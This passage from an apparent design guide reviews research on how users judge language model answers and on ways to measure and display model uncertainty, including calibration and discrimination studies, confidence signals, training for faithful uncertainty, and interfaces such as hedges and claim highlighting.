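A score of 0 is perfect. The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Someone can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

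In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers called the differences between people and models on these measures the "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap". The results were:

| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Model | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | People, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Model | 0.154 | 0.746 |
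| | People, usual explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Model | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | People, usual explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | People, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities contained much more information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations didn't convey it. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap both need to be measured, since GPT-4o mini had a small calibration gap (0.024) but the widest discrimination gap of the three models.

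On the multiple-choice questions, most of people's calibration error came from overconfidence. The choice of questions probably made this look worse than it would in ordinary use. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included more hard questions than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone whose expectations suited typical trivia would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for AUC, which does not depend on people's average level of confidence.

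Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short explanations, and an answer accompanied only by a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median explanation had 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. Confidence rose with each increase in length. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and phrase, and the data favoured no real difference. Designers who add detail to help users judge an answer may only make it more persuasive.

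The researchers also had the models begin their explanations by saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. People were more confident when the wording was more certain. For the "matched wording" rows in the table, the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" responses when the model's confidence was at or below 65%, "sure" responses when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" responses when it was in between. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

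This was a simulation, since no participant used an interface that matched its wording throughout. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, still better than with the usual explanations but by a smaller margin. In a further experiment, 81 people read explanations from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 that the models had rewritten with different levels of certainty, and the pattern was the same. This shows that the effect persists when the phrasing changes, but the experiment was run by the same researchers on two of the same models, so it doesn't show that the effect holds for current models.

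Better judgments of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not change participants' accuracy. They could recognise a doubtful answer more often but had no better one to replace it with. A real user might look the answer up, and matched wording could help by showing which answers to check first, but the experiments did not test this.

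These results support the objection to asking users to adapt. Changing how the product expressed uncertainty improved people's judgments without any training, and the company already had access to the information it needed to make that change. When a company can fix the wording, doing so is better than teaching users to distrust confident prose.

### How people generalise from one answer

Steyvers and colleagues asked people about an answer in front of them. People also have to decide which tasks to give a model in the first place, before seeing how it does. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied that decision in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They propose that users see a few answers, infer what else the model can do and then use it for the tasks where they expect success. Its accuracy in use therefore depends on what people choose to ask:

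accuracy in use = sum over questions x of h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. A standard benchmark fixes the questions in advance, but with real users, h changes with their beliefs about the model.

As a result, a model that is at least as good as another on every question can be less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose there are ten questions of each of the three types. Users of the first model quickly learn its limits and ask only the ten arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. Users of the second see it solve a hard problem, assume it can do all mathematics and ask all 30 questions,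 of which it gets 20 right. Its accuracy is 67%, compared with 100% for the first model. But its users also get ten more right answers, so they are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples through an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. A pilot showed that seeing one answer usually has no effect on expectations about another randomly chosen question, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs of questions where it would. They then used BERT to predict people's reactions to other pairs.

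Mistakes affected beliefs more than successes did. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make people doubt the model on both. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one, but the pattern does not always hold for language models. Llama 2 70B worked out which positions players held on a football team after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not pick out which of two simple scenarios was clearly wrong.

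Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted expectations with the performance of eight models. For each question, the score was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the probability of success that people would expect, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user who sets α at 1 would use the model whenever they expected it to be right at least half the time. At α = 99, they would want to be 99% sure. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At 99% it scored lowest, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest with 0.392.

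The paper concludes that more capable models can inspire false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. The researchers divided each model's score by the highest score possible for that model, so making fewer mistakes did not improve GPT-4's result. At the 99% threshold, the result depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. The scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca imply that people would give either model roughly a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. People seem to have been about equally bad at anticipating the two models' failures, and GPT-4 had fewer. All eight models are now old, and the survey covered only what people infer from a single answer. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may be better at predicting its mistakes.

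### Finding out what users believe

Designers have to infer users' mental models from what people say or do, and different methods pick up different beliefs. In the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) warn that the methods also assume different things about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

One of their examples involves .gitignore, a file in which programmers list material that Git, a program for recording versions of their code, should leave out. A user might wrongly believe that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files, and so let it send sensitive data to an outside company.

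An interviewer could discover this belief by asking what the agent can see. Interviews reveal people's reasons in their own words, but they miss beliefs that neither person thinks to mention. A question can also prompt someone to make up a theory that has never guided their behaviour. Asking people to think aloud while they work reduces that problem, but the belief about .gitignore will come up only if the task involves such a file. In the teach-back method, participants explain the system to someone else, which can expose gaps in their understanding but favours people who are good at explaining.

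Researchers sometimes ask participants to draw how a system works. A drawing might show the agent entirely on the user's computer, with no line to the company's servers, revealing a mistake the user would not have put into words. Error rates are much harder to draw. In card sorting, people group cards that name tasks or functions, showing which ones they think are alike. Someone who groups "finds relevant cases" with "checks that cases exist" may expect a legal assistant to do both. But the researchers choose the cards, so they may leave out the distinction that matters most.

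In prediction tests, researchers show people a case and ask what the system will do, or whether its answer will be right. The surveys by Vafa and colleagues and by Steyvers and colleagues both use this method. Researchers can score the predictions against the system's actual behaviour and compare many people, which is difficult with drawings or interviews. They can also ask about a chatbot's traits, such as whether it will agree with a user who is wrong. But people can make correct predictions from false beliefs. For example, a user who wrongly thinks an agent cannot open a secret file will still predict correctly if the agent happens not to open it during the test.

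Researchers can infer what users believe about AI from the instructions they write for it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI write instructions for a long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They gave the colleague broad goals and room to explore. For the AI, they wrote detailed steps, supplied background documents and specified when it had to stop and report back. One participant expected it to "steamroll right ahead" otherwise. The instructions suggest that these users saw AI as a very knowledgeable but literal-minded worker with poor judgment. Petridis and colleagues did not run the instructions on any system, so the study cannot show whether the extra detail was necessary.

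For a product team, interviews and prediction tests work best together. A few interviews can uncover beliefs the designers had not imagined, and a prediction test can then show how common those beliefs are and whether they are true.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Onboarding is a product's introduction for new users, such as a tutorial or worked examples. Sanchez and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1984 in which people who understood a system's inner workings performed better, remembered more and applied their learning to other situations. Much of that work, however, concerned devices and programs with fixed rules. A lawyer could not identify which of six citations is false just by knowing that a language model predicts tokens. Knowledge of the subject may not be enough either. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic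 had an AUC of 0.600 when judging the model's answers, against 0.579 for the others, but there was no good evidence of a real difference.

Vafa and colleagues did not test a tutorial, but their survey suggests what one should contain. A tutorial that shows only impressive successes encourages people to expect the model to succeed on similar problems. Pairing each success with a similar task that the model fails would show where that expectation is wrong. Because mistakes influence people more than successes do, showing too many of them, or showing the model getting very easy questions wrong, could discourage people from using the model for work it does well.

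A description of known failures is more specific. A legal assistant might come with a warning that it is much less accurate on recent law than on old law. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, using this difference could raise the number of right decisions from 60 to 80 at best. Real users may gain less because they don't read the description or apply it badly. A description also helps only if the failures have a pattern that people can recognise. The two football problems looked nearly the same, and no short description would have let a user predict which one Llama 2 would fail. Developers also need to update descriptions when the model changes, or users will learn to avoid tasks that it can now do.

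Feedback on correctness has more direct experimental support. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, people distinguished a reliable model from an unreliable one only if they learned the right answer after each conversation. But one model was always right and the other always wrong, which is much easier to notice than occasional errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who checks ten of its answers has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes, and could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

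Few products can immediately show users whether an answer was right, since a product that could detect a mistake could have corrected it. Some mistakes become clear later, when a program fails its tests or a court cannot find a cited case. An interface could show users these mistakes by subject, along with the questions that led to them. One user's ten checks across all of law may reveal no pattern, but many users' combined checks could show that most mistakes concern recent cases.

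## Get a confidence signal from the model

Users' combined checks can show that a model is weak on recent law, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. To warn a user about that answer, a product needs a confidence signal, which is any quantity it can take from the model to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Designers mostly choose among four signals.

| Signal | How a product obtains it | Extra cost | Access needed | Main weakness |
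|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities the model computed while writing | Almost none | The probabilities, which many commercial services withhold | They depend on wording as well as truth |
| Agreement | Asks the same question several times and counts the commonest answer | One full answer per repeat | Text only | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Stated number | Asks the model for a percentage | A few tokens | Text only | Often too high |
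| Hedge | Asks the model to put its confidence into words, then converts them to a number | A few tokens, plus research on how people read the words | Text only | Readers disagree about what the words mean |

### Token probabilities

Because the whole answer to a multiple-choice question can be one token, the option's letter, software can calculate confidence from the probability of each letter just before the model answers. It divides each probability by the total for all the options so that the results add up to 1. If A has 0.54, B has 0.18, and C and D have 0.09 each, the total is 0.90 and the confidence in A is 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60.

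Free text has no such token. The Canberra example showed how different wordings divide up the probability of one correct claim, and length and filler words also distort the score. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence giving the year of a court decision. Nine predictable tokens each have a probability of 0.98, and the year has a probability of 0.30. The average is 0.91, which hides the low probability of the year, the only token that matters. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25, but a product shrinks with every added token, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. Even the year's own probability measures only how likely it is to come next in the text, which could be high because the training data repeats a mistaken date.

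According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a single token is too small to carry a meaning, and a whole answer is often too large to judge for correctness. Some methods therefore estimate confidence for each claim in an answer. Claim-Conditioned Probability uses a second model to split the answer into claims, then combines the token probabilities within each one. A product could then report doubt about a year, for example, without casting doubt on the rest of the sentence.

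Anyone can read these probabilities from an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Commercial services return them as log-probabilities, but not for every model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that they were available from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

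The probabilities are also harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. The trace may almost completely determine the answer before the model states it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same 8-billion-parameter model. A high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but could predict a wrong one with reasoning on.

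### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, a product samples several answers to one question and divides the count of the commonest by the total. If seven of ten answers are "B", the confidence in B is 0.7. Free-text answers must first go into groups with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, a measure from Kuhn and colleagues that *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) describes, then calculates how widely the answers are spread over meanings:

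semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of p × log p

Here p can be the share of samples with a given meaning. If nine of ten samples name Canberra, in whatever words, and one names Sydney, the entropy is 0.33 using natural logarithms. If each sample named a different city, it would be 2.30.

Repeated answers from the same model are not independent evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with a known version had a similar result, with average agreement of 0.89 and accuracy of 0.48. GPT-4.1 is now old and does not use a reasoning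 trace.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem from two sizes of the Qwen3 model and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For example, if the wrong answers are 7, 7, 7 and 9, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across five tests. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so choosing the majority answer remained about as useful overall. However, the remaining mistakes are harder to catch in a product that warns users when answers disagree.

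### Calibration error and discrimination

A percentage that a model writes is generated text, and it need not match the model's token probabilities or its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was unclear. The model resolved 9 of the other 87.

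| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Steyvers and colleagues calculated for people's estimates:

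ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) ÷ 87 = 0.513

The stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine problems. The chances still ranked the problems better than guessing would, with an AUC of 0.714 compared with 0.5, though nine successes are too few to estimate the AUC precisely. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could reasonably use the ratings to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve.

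The opposite failure is easier to miss. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 150 right, and a designer can choose between two signals that each split the answers in half.

| Signal | Higher half | Lower half | ECE | AUC | Mistakes in the lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 marked 80%, 80 right | 100 marked 70%, 70 right | 0 | 0.57 | 30 of 50 |
| Q | 100 marked 99%, 99 right | 100 marked 51%, 51 right | 0 | 0.82 | 49 of 50 |

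Both signals are perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check 100 answers would find 25 mistakes by picking answers at random, 30 by using P to choose them, and 49 by using Q. A designer who has tested a model on enough questions can often correct poor calibration by relabelling the scores, for example by displaying Khaitan's "80–89%" band as 38%. Relabelling can't turn P into Q, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

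ECE also depends on where the bands begin and end, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. This is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score needs no bands. It is 0.185 for P and 0.130 for Q. In their test of 15 models on 200 private four-option questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and stating 25% each time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it can't replace separate measures of calibration and discrimination. Still, the spread in scores suggests that a stated percentage may be usable from one model and useless from another made by the same company.

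### Four signals in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared all four signals in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on the same 1,000 four-option questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi. They measured agreement over ten samples.

To score hedges, the researchers first had to find out how people read them. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty and selected 80 per language. For each language, they recruited ten crowd workers, all self-reported native speakers, who marked the lowest and highest chance the AI seemed to give its answer of being right. Removing people who failed attention checks left ten readers each for English, French, German and Italian, nine for Japanese, eight for Chinese and seven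 for Hindi.

In English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%, so even a single reader took a typical hedge to cover more than 20 percentage points. For some phrases, such as "I guess d", readers' ranges fell into separate groups with no overlap. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than speakers of the other five languages did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values.

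Seven to ten people are too few to represent the speakers of a language. GPT-5 mini also wrote different phrases in each language, so some of the variation may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The attention checks removed anyone whose range for a highly certain phrase started below 40%, which could have excluded some sincere but unusual readings. The study gives good reason not to translate "probably" into one fixed percentage, but its averages are not reliable enough for a product to use as standard translations.

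On the multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedges, and stated numbers. The stated numbers clustered on multiples of five and were sometimes below 25%, which makes little sense for the preferred option out of four. Asking for a hedge also made the token probabilities less calibrated. Their average expected calibration error was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter and 0.28 when it added a hedge after seeing examples. Larger models were better calibrated. English had the lowest calibration error, although its lead over French could be due to chance.

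The ranking did not hold for free-text answers. Terranova and colleagues gave five of the models 500 questions per language without the answer options and compared average token probability with hedges. Hedges had the lower ECE, 0.490 against 0.537, but the AUCs were 0.564 and 0.554, only slightly better than guessing. Most chatbot answers are free text, so the failure of both signals matters more to a designer than their ranking. All these models are far smaller than the ones behind leading products.

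Terranova and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Tuning made token probabilities and agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but less well calibrated. Tuning also improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers, partly because tuned models are better at producing a rating in the requested form.

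*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also found that tuning harmed the calibration of token probabilities. For a small Qwen3 model, tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy from 68% to 73% but also raised ECE from 0.04 to 0.24. Unlike Terranova and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning made the calibration of stated confidence worse too. This may be because they asked for a rating of every option, including those the model would have rejected, whereas Terranova and colleagues used only the answer the model chose.

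### What stated confidence measures

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They showed six open-weight models a question and a possible answer, placed in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence averaged 18 points higher if stated as a percentage and 27 points higher if rated on a scale of words. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

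A product can reduce the bias by pasting the model's answer into a new user message and asking for a rating there, which takes one short extra request. Across the six models, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for percentage ratings and 0.26 for ratings in words. The models were still overconfident. Their ratings of a question's four options should total 100%, but the average total was 135% or more. Confidence in right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily, so the lower ratings may not help users much in deciding which answers to check.

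A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's likelihood of being correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two predictions.

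Stated confidence could show the same gap even if it were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however well or badly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median AUC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Part of a stated "90%" seems to reflect the model's tendency to stand by an answer and to be unrelated to whether the answer is true.

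The evidence is less clear for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poorer basis for comparison. The gap appeared in 15 of 16 comparisons, but stated confidence identified correct answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. For a product built on a commercial reasoning model, a stated number may be the best easily obtained signal, provided the designer tests it on the product's own questions.

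### Training models to express their uncertainty

Developers can also train a model so that its wording matches its internal uncertainty. Researchers call this faithful calibration, to distinguish it from factual calibration, which compares confidence with the share of correct answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for it in several steps:

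1. The model writes a group of responses to one question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence.
2. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from how consistently other samples support it.
3. They calculate the share of sentences whose stated score is close to the internal one.
4. The model predicts that share for its own response.
5. Training makes the better responses in the group more likely, with extra weight for accurate self-prediction.

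The quality of the self-prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies its advantage on faithfulness by 1 + Z. For example, if half of a response's scores match, predicting 50% gives a multiplier of 2, and predicting 90% gives 1.84. The reward also includes correctness, factual calibration and the required format. In a separate stage, another model rewrites the scores as hedges, so a product can change its phrasing without retraining.

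Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting as hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with prompts designed to make their hedges more faithful. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. The new method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is large for Qwen, but it may not be due to self-prediction. The multiplier is close to 2 for most plausible predictions, so the method also puts more weight on faithfulness in general.

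Faithfulness helps users only as far as the model's internal confidence is accurate. Liu and colleagues estimate that confidence from agreement among samples, which can be high when a model repeats the same mistake. If a model's samples agree 90% of the time on questions it gets right half the time, a perfectly faithful version would report 90% confidence. Training did make internal confidence more accurate, lowering its Brier score from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. For Llama, however, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it further, to 0.20.

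## Show uncertainty in words, numbers or highlighting

Designers have to decide whether to show a model's uncertainty, whether it applies to the whole answer, a claim or a word, and how to display it. They also need to explain the display, because people disagree about what "85% confident" or "likely" means.

### Whether to show uncertainty

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers. These were correct for four of the eight questions. Everyone could also search the web.

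Some participants saw only plain answers. For others, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges were unrelated to correctness and any effect came from the words alone.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
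|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Correct, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

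First-person hedges made people agree with the system less, have less confidence in it and answer more accurately than plain answers did. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the system got wrong. The differences for impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. People without AI did best, which might be expected because the system was wrong half the time.

These results don't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. When Kim and colleagues compared them directly, the only reliable difference was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system (2.91 against 3.36 on a five-point scale). In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones. The gap in the first-person group was smaller (79.5% against 73.4%) and could be due to chance. Perhaps first-person hedges made people warier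 of the whole system, including its unhedged answers.

A hedge can also do harm, because it makes people doubt right answers. In the impersonal group, hedging raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the system was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the system was right. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, the expected change in accuracy from hedging it, in percentage points, is

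change = 15.2 × p − 11.7 × (1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 43%. Hedging every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would leave users about nine points worse off. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a threshold of roughly 30%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis that has wide margins of error and treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, so a product team should estimate its own threshold. But they suggest that hedging every answer is a poor default.

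Hedges also encouraged people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said it could not answer the question properly. A few suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem more human, and readers who believe that have less reason to check.

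### Answer, claim or word

A hedge at the start of an answer seems to apply to everything after it, even if only one fact is uncertain. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more specific displays. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The other groups each saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

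Shading words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no reliable sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Showing scores for each step left agreement about the same but reduced checking. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no reliable differences. The detailed diagram may have made people think someone had already checked the answers.

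The experiment can't show that the unit alone caused these effects, because the shading used token probabilities, the other displays used numbers the model had stated, and each display had its own graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues also suspect that overconfident scores limited how well any of the displays could work. Word shading can mark harmless choices of wording, because token probabilities depend on phrasing as well as truth.

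A claim, such as the date of an event, may be a better unit for showing uncertainty because users can look it up. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be true. Those who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted it less once they saw the errors marked. However, the researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so the study didn't test how people react when a real confidence signal is wrong.

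Highlighting can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their answers that came from the user's question. Under time pressure, the highlights helped people recognise right answers, but when an answer was wrong, they tended to convince people it was right. By contrast, Bo and colleagues found that highlighting doubtful words reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

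### U-Lens, a design for long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and few users will check them all. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, designed an interface to help people choose which claims to check. They first asked 12 people to read long answers, mark anything that seemed doubtful and explain their thinking aloud. Participants marked words, sentences and whole passages, and sometimes the relation between two statements. For example, one asked how an astronomical object could have been observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968.

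U-Lens therefore highlights all these kinds of possible problems in the text. A panel beside the answer lists them in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains the concern and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model a specific question. Users can hide low-priority items and adjust how much detail they see to suit their knowledge of the subject.

For words, sentences and passages, the priority score is

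priority = 1 − P(supported | generation signals, type of text)

The generation signals are quantities recorded while the model writes. Mei and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to turn them into a probability, using 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers. Another language model had used web searches to label each piece as supported or not. For conflicts between statements, U-Lens uses the confidence of the language model that detected the conflict. A high conflict score means only that two statements seem hard to reconcile.

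In the user study, 18 people each prepared two answers to pass on to a teammate, one with U-Lens and one with a simpler interface that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same statistical model. Each person could make five checks per answer.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 | Yes |
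| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 | Yes |

U-Lens was much better at directing people to errors than at helping them work out what was wrong. Nearly all of their checks with U-Lens concerned real errors, but they reached the wrong verdict on more than a quarter of them. After finding a suspicious claim, users still need evidence that settles whether it is correct.

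The ranking also led some people to neglect the rest of the answer. Six participants worried that following the marks had fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention. One said of an error in unmarked text that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But another put extra effort into looking for problems U-Lens had missed. A low number of checks on correct text doesn't show how many errors remained elsewhere.

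The participants were aged 18 to 26 and used language models regularly, and the researchers excluded answers that were almost flawless or full of mistakes. U-Lens would have less to find in a nearly perfect answer, so its marks might mostly waste time. The study also can't separate the effects of the ranking and the explanations. Eight participants thought the cards had too much information or were repetitive, so a shorter version might work just as well.

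### Labels, percentages, bubbles, wording and sources

In the largest of these experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) compared several ways to display uncertainty. They also ran eight interviews and a survey. All the participants lived in the United States and used AI regularly.

The survey of 1,000 adults suggests that people want to know when a chatbot is unsure, especially about serious matters. For health advice, 79% said this was important, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for games and role-play. Almost 95% said they sometimes but not always checked answers, most often by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

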